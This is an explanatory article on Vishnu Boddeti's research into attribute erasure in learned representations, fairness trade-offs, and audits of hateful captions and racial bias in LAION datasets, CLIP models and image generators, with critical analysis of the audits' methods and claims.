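Here $J_y$ is the smallest error any predictor can achieve on the task from the encoder's output, $J_s$ is the smallest error any adversary can achieve on the sensitive attribute, and $\alpha$ is the least adversary error the user will accept. In practice they minimised $(1-\lambda)J_y-\lambda J_s$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only the task matters) to 1 (only hiding the attribute matters).

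The theorem assumes that the encoder, predictor and adversary are all linear, that error means squared error, and that no input feature is a combination of the others. Even then, the problem is neither convex nor differentiable, so the usual step-by-step methods can get stuck. But it has an exact answer. If the input features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the answer depends on the matrix

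$$B=\lambda\,C_{xs}C_{xs}^{T}-(1-\lambda)\,C_{xy}C_{xy}^{T}$$

where $C_{xs}$ and $C_{xy}$ are the covariances of the features with the sensitive attribute and with the task. The best encoder keeps the directions (eigenvectors) for which $B$ has negative eigenvalues and discards the rest. For other features, the formula includes an extra rescaling.

Suppose one feature has a covariance of 0.5 with income and 0 with gender, and a second feature has the reverse. At $\lambda=0.5$, the eigenvalues are −0.125 for the income feature and +0.125 for the gender feature, so the encoder keeps the first and drops the second. When features carry information about both income and gender, the eigenvectors are mixtures of the features.

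Unlike adversarial training, this gives the best possible encoder in one calculation and also determines how many numbers the representation should have. Sadeghi and colleagues also derived limits on how well the task can be done and how much of the attribute can leak. For example, a single feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with the task leaves at least 64% of the variation in the task unexplained. These limits are exact only for the data used to compute them.

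In a test on US census records, the method had to predict income while hiding gender. The adversary guessed gender correctly 67.4% of the time, exactly what it would score by always guessing the more common gender. The method predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, slightly below the 84.4% and 84.6% of two methods that use adversarial training, but it offered more certainty and hid gender better than they did.

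The kernel version first transforms the inputs nonlinearly and then solves the same kind of problem, so the encoder can be nonlinear. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) continued this line of work, and *FairerCLIP* (2024) applied kernel functions to CLIP, a type of model that places images and text in one space. Boddeti and his colleagues have also measured racial bias in CLIP models. CLIP can label an image without further training by finding the nearest description. If a person's gender affects where their photograph is placed, it can also affect the label. FairerCLIP is designed to correct these predictions with functions built from weighted similarities to example data.

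### Adversaries that are not linear

The kernel method's guarantee still covers only linear adversaries. Suppose a representation is a single number: 0 for everyone in one group, and either −1 or +1, equally often, for everyone in the other. Its covariance with group membership is zero, so a linear adversary can't use it to predict the group, but an adversary that squares the number identifies the group every time. Sadeghi and colleagues tested their encoders against a small neural network, but a good result against one network doesn't show that the encoders would withstand others.

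*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) addresses this problem for the representations inside language models. According to the paper, existing methods of erasing an attribute remain vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries. Obliviator measures the nonlinear dependence between the representation and the attribute, and repeats a two-step procedure to reduce it. Researchers can therefore track how much task performance falls as more of the attribute is erased, a full curve that earlier work had overlooked.

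More capable language models tend to keep different properties more separate in their representations, and Obliviator could erase an attribute from these models with less damage to the task. It also held up against the nonlinear adversaries in the tests and gave the best trade-off between erasure and task performance of the methods compared. These results are experimental, so a stronger adversary might still recover some information about the attribute.

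### How much accuracy fairness costs

Fairness has a similar problem, because there are several ways to measure it. Demographic parity requires a system to accept the same share of each group. Equalised opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group.

A representation that satisfies equalised opportunity can fail demographic parity, and vice versa. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified, a system that accepts exactly the qualified people satisfies equalised opportunity but not parity, since it accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women. A system that accepts 45 of each satisfies parity. But even if it picks qualified people first, it fails equalised opportunity, because it accepts all the qualified women and only 75% of the qualified men.

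*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) notes that most earlier work had studied the trade-off between accuracy and fairness only for demographic parity, and calls equalised opportunity more relevant in practice. It distinguishes two limits on what a system can achieve. The label-space trade-off depends only on the labels. In the example, any system that satisfies parity must make at least 30 mistakes among the 200 people, so its accuracy cannot exceed 85%, however good its data. The data-space trade-off is the best any system can achieve from the actual inputs, such as photographs, which may not contain enough information to reach the label-space limit.

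The two limits divide combinations of accuracy and fairness into three regions: those that the available data allow, those that would need better data, and those that no data could make possible. The paper's method, U-FaTE, estimates the limits numerically from examples with an input, a task label and a demographic label. Its tests include CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, and the estimates serve as a benchmark for representations from existing models. A developer can then see whether a model's unfairness is unavoidable for the task or whether a better representation was available. But the data-space limit is an estimate, and a better method could beat it.

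## Audits of LAION and of the models trained on it

FairerCLIP is meant to correct a CLIP model's biased labels after training. From 2023, Boddeti also worked on audits that checked training data for harmful content and finished models for bias. The first three concern LAION and the CLIP models trained on it, and a fourth covers image generators.

### How LAION and CLIP fit together

LAION took its image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are alt-text, the text a page attaches to an image. Alt-text should describe a picture to people who can't see it, but it may be a product name, a joke or a string of search terms. LAION-400M, with 400 million pairs, was meant as an open counterpart to the private collection OpenAI used to train CLIP. LAION-2B-en, the English part of the later LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion pairs. The image generator Stable Diffusion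 was trained on LAION data, and Google used LAION-400M in training its own generator, Imagen.

A CLIP model contains two neural networks, one for images and one for text, and training brings their outputs for a picture and its caption close together. When the model labels a photograph, it also gives each candidate description a probability. If $c_j$ is the similarity between the photograph and description $j$, that probability is

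$$p_j=\frac{e^{100c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100c_k}}$$

Two descriptions with similarities of 0.25 and 0.23 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, so a small difference in similarity can produce a high-confidence label.

LAION also used a CLIP model to filter its data, dropping image-text pairs with a similarity below 0.30 for LAION-400M and below 0.28 for LAION-5B. The filter tests only whether the text matches the image, so an offensive caption that matches can pass.

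### Hateful captions

Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, the independent researchers Vinay Prabhu and Sang Han, and Boddeti wrote *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023). They asked whether the larger dataset had a higher proportion of hateful captions, and whether models trained on it were more biased. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face joined them for *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), a version presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. This version left out the model tests and added a test of LAION's safety filter.

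Birhane and Prabhu share first authorship of both papers. Boddeti is fourth author on each, and neither paper lists individual contributions. The code is in Prabhu's public repository, which suggests that Boddeti did not lead the experiments.

For the caption audit, they sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. This gave 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. A classifier called pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it was aimed at a specific target, and that it was aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions whose probability is above a chosen threshold $t$:

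$$\mathrm{HCR}(t)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(p_i>t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of captions, $p_i$ is the probability for caption $i$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% of captions for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, also had the higher rate at every other threshold.

The reported increase of 12.26% is the smallest consistent with the 95% confidence intervals, which were 0.292–0.304% for the smaller dataset and 0.341–0.347% for the larger. Birhane and colleagues compared the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The measured rates differ by 0.046 percentage points, an increase of about 15%.

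A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large. The increase is small, about one extra flagged caption in every 2,200, but it adds up over billions of pairs. At the smaller dataset's rate, LAION-2B-en would have at most 7.1 million flagged captions, while its own measured rate implies at least 7.9 million.

The papers don't make clear what the rate counts. Both give the same figures, 0.298% and 0.344%, for captions that exceed the threshold on any of the three probabilities and for captions that exceed it on the "hateful" probability alone. The figures could match only if almost every flagged caption was flagged as hateful. But two of five sample captions in the first paper exceed 0.5 only on another probability, so one set of figures is probably mislabeled.

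The classifier also raises doubts because it has no reported error rate on alt-text. One of the flagged samples is the name of a T-shirt with a rude slogan. If LAION-2B-en has more slogans and pornography titles, the share of its text that gets flagged could be higher without a matching increase in hate speech. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged relying on one classifier and asked others to repeat the audit with different ones.

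LAION's safety filter gives each image a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, based only on the image and not its caption. LAION recommends a cut-off of 0.5. Among the image-caption pairs that passed, 0.24% of captions were still probably hateful, so the filter had lowered the rate by less than a third. Some inoffensive pictures had captions describing sexual violence against women. Birhane and colleagues recommended filtering text and images together and publishing the raw scores, so that someone building a generator for children's stories could set a stricter threshold than someone making stock photographs.

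### Eight labels for 597 portraits

The model tests in the first paper used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The people in them had consented, been paid, and identified their own race and gender from a short list. They all have neutral expressions and wear the same grey T-shirt, so clothing and pose can't explain differences between groups.

The model matched each portrait to one of eight descriptions: a photo of a human being, an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person. Birhane and colleagues added the first and took the other seven from OpenAI's bias test of CLIP. They compared three versions of ViT-L/14, a CLIP design with 428 million parameters, each trained on different data.

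| Training data | "Human being", all portraits | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private collection | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| LAION-400M | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

Judged only by their accuracy on ImageNet, the usual test, such models improved from 73.9% with LAION-400M to 75.4% with LAION-2B-en.

However, the labels were very restrictive. They didn't include "man" or "woman", and few web captions are likely to call a portrait a photo of a human being. The percentages show how often each of eight odd descriptions was the closest match, and are weak evidence of how often the model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. Differences between groups are more informative, since the labels were the same for every portrait.

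### The reversal in smaller models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models, ten trained on LAION-400M and four on LAION-2B-en. Sepehr Dehdashtian of Michigan State is equal first author with Birhane, and Boddeti is last of the four authors. The code is in Dehdashtian's repository, so Michigan State probably had a larger part in this paper than in the two earlier ones.

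Three model designs were available in versions trained on each dataset. The table shows how often each design labelled a portrait "criminal", first when trained on LAION-400M and then when trained on LAION-2B-en. The two ViT-B designs have about 150 million parameters each.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
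| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |

The effect of the larger dataset does reverse with model size. "Criminal" became much more common for every group in ViT-L/14 but less common for men of every race in both smaller designs. Only one of the 14 models was a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en, so the finding for large models depends on that one model. The abstract reports increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men, but these are percentage points.

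As the label "criminal" became less common in ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models, the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 points to 46. Part of that increase is arithmetic, since the gap can't be large when nearly everyone gets the label. The results for women are less clear. For Black women in ViT-B/16, one chart shows a fall of 11 points and another a rise of about 10, probably because the charts average over different sets of models.

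In the ViT-L/14 results for Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 points, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. Nearly all of the change was from one offensive label to another. "Human being" fell most for White women, by 56 points, and Latina women, by 41, compared with 15 for Black women. In the first paper, Birhane and colleagues had instead described a shift from "human being" to "criminal", especially for Black people.

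In its headline announcing the paper, the Mozilla Foundation (2024) said that models trained on larger datasets are more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. This fits the results for ViT-L/14 but contradicts most of those for the smaller models.

### Whether size is the cause

In both papers that include tests of models, Birhane and colleagues wrote that the harm "could be directly attributed to dataset scaling". The evidence is too weak to support this, because they compared only two datasets, which differ in more than size.

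Birhane and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the increase in hateful captions. LAION-2B-en used a looser image-caption filter, and LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach its target. If either explanation is right, a larger dataset built with more care might show no increase. The first would be easy to test, because LAION's files include the similarity score of every pair. A researcher could recalculate the Hate Content Rate for LAION-2B-en using only pairs that score at least 0.30.

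The models were also trained differently. The ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M went through its data 32 times, or about 12.8 billion pairs, in batches of 38,400. The one trained on LAION-2B-en went through 32 billion pairs in batches of about 82,000. Birhane and colleagues noted that batch size might have affected the results. Isolating the effect of dataset size would require training the same model in the same way on random subsets of one dataset, preferably several times for each size.

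Birhane and colleagues also conceded that different labels, different wording or a ViT-B model could have reversed their findings. But they said they had made the most standard choice at every step, copying OpenAI's labels and the published example code. This is a good defence against the charge that they picked a favourable set-up. It doesn't show that the result holds for other set-ups, and in the 2024 tests the result didn't hold for smaller models.

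### Later studies and LAION's response

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of the two datasets, but other studies are relevant to parts of it. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the snap judgements people make from faces. They found that the larger a CLIP model's training dataset, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. This supports the idea that scale affects social bias, though the audits measured a different kind of bias.

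*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) gives better evidence that bias passes from data to models. It labels the people in all of LAION-400M by perceived gender and race. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, were linked to crime-related content more often than expected. In CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset, 60–70% of the gender bias could be predicted from how often each gender appeared with particular categories in the text. The study covers only one dataset, so it cannot show what happens as a dataset grows.

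The animal labels seem to be a smaller problem. In the 2024 tests, their rate changed by less than two points for any group. *DataComp* (2023), a project on filtering web data for such models, reports a similar test in which its models classified at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human.

LAION does not appear to have replied publicly to the audits. It withdrew its datasets in December 2023 for a different reason, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION still favours large datasets. In 2026, it listed a web-scale audio collection and a video dataset of 13 million hours on its *News & releases* page, where it credited LAION-5B with giving computer vision open data on that scale.

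### OASIS and stereotypes in generated images

The fourth audit is entirely from Michigan State. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, argued that earlier tests of image generators had confused stereotypes with bias in general. A generator that draws mostly female doctors is biased, but it doesn't repeat the stereotype that doctors are men. They counted an attribute as a stereotype only if it appears more often in the generated images than in real life:

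$$\Psi=\max(0,\;P-P^*)$$

$P$ is the share of generated images with the attribute, and $P^*$ is its share among the real people concerned. Stable Diffusion 2 (SDv2), Stable Diffusion 3 (SDv3) and FLUX.1 each generated 2,000 images for each nationality. A language model suggested which attributes to check.

| Nationality and attribute | Real share used ($P^*$) | SDv2 | SDv3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
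| Iranian, turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Iranian, beard | 34% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 83.5% |
| Indian, man | 51% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 31.6% |
| Mexican, moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

SDv3 scored 68.8 points for turbans. FLUX.1 scored zero for Indian men because it generated too few of them. The newer models generally scored lower, with exceptions such as FLUX.1's score for Mexican moustaches.

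Combining nationality with profession made the gender imbalance worse. Men appeared in 78% of SDv3's images of doctors, 98% of its images of Indian doctors and 100% of its images of Iranian doctors. Dehdashtian and colleagues concluded that balancing the training data can't solve the problem, because nobody could collect enough images for every combination.

A generator could score well by producing the same man and the same woman repeatedly, so a second measure, WALS, estimates how much the images vary along an attribute. SDv3's images tended to vary less, even where the model had reduced a stereotype.

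The other two tools look for the origin of stereotypes. StOP searches for the captions that best match a cluster of similar images. For one cluster of Iranian faces, it found captions with "Imam" and "Sheikh", though the original prompt had mentioned only nationality. As the generator turns noise into a picture, SPI measures whether each step moves the image towards or away from an attribute. In one Iranian example, age and beard emerged within the first three steps. Some early estimates of the final picture had a turban and beard even when the finished one had neither.

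The direct comparisons of generated images are more convincing than some of the scores. The sombrero scores are based on a real-world share of 50%, which can't be right, and they would be far higher with a realistic figure. The same 50% appears for several other kinds of clothing. Dehdashtian and colleagues used a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B to detect the attributes, so that model's biases may have affected the counts. They reported that stereotypes were worse for nationalities with fewer internet users, but three countries are too few to establish a trend.

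### Joint recommendations and Boddeti's own statements

Birhane and colleagues argue for more openness, even though their LAION audits reflect badly on an open project. Outsiders could examine LAION's data because LAION had published it, but they had no access to OpenAI's and Google's private collections. Birhane and colleagues called for independent auditors to have legally enforceable access to training datasets. They also asked dataset builders to document and justify choices such as the similarity cut-off, and asked developers to audit their models and keep them out of high-stakes uses where necessary.

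Auditors need computing resources as well as access to the data, because just downloading LAION-2B-en takes 6.2 TB of storage. Birhane and colleagues therefore wanted funders, regulators and the research community to provide computing power for independent auditors. They also encouraged companies to audit themselves, but considered such audits less credible.

Boddeti shares these positions as a co-author. He does not appear to have made any public statement of his own on AI risk or regulation. When the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the first paper, it listed him as an author but attributed the research to Birhane "and others".
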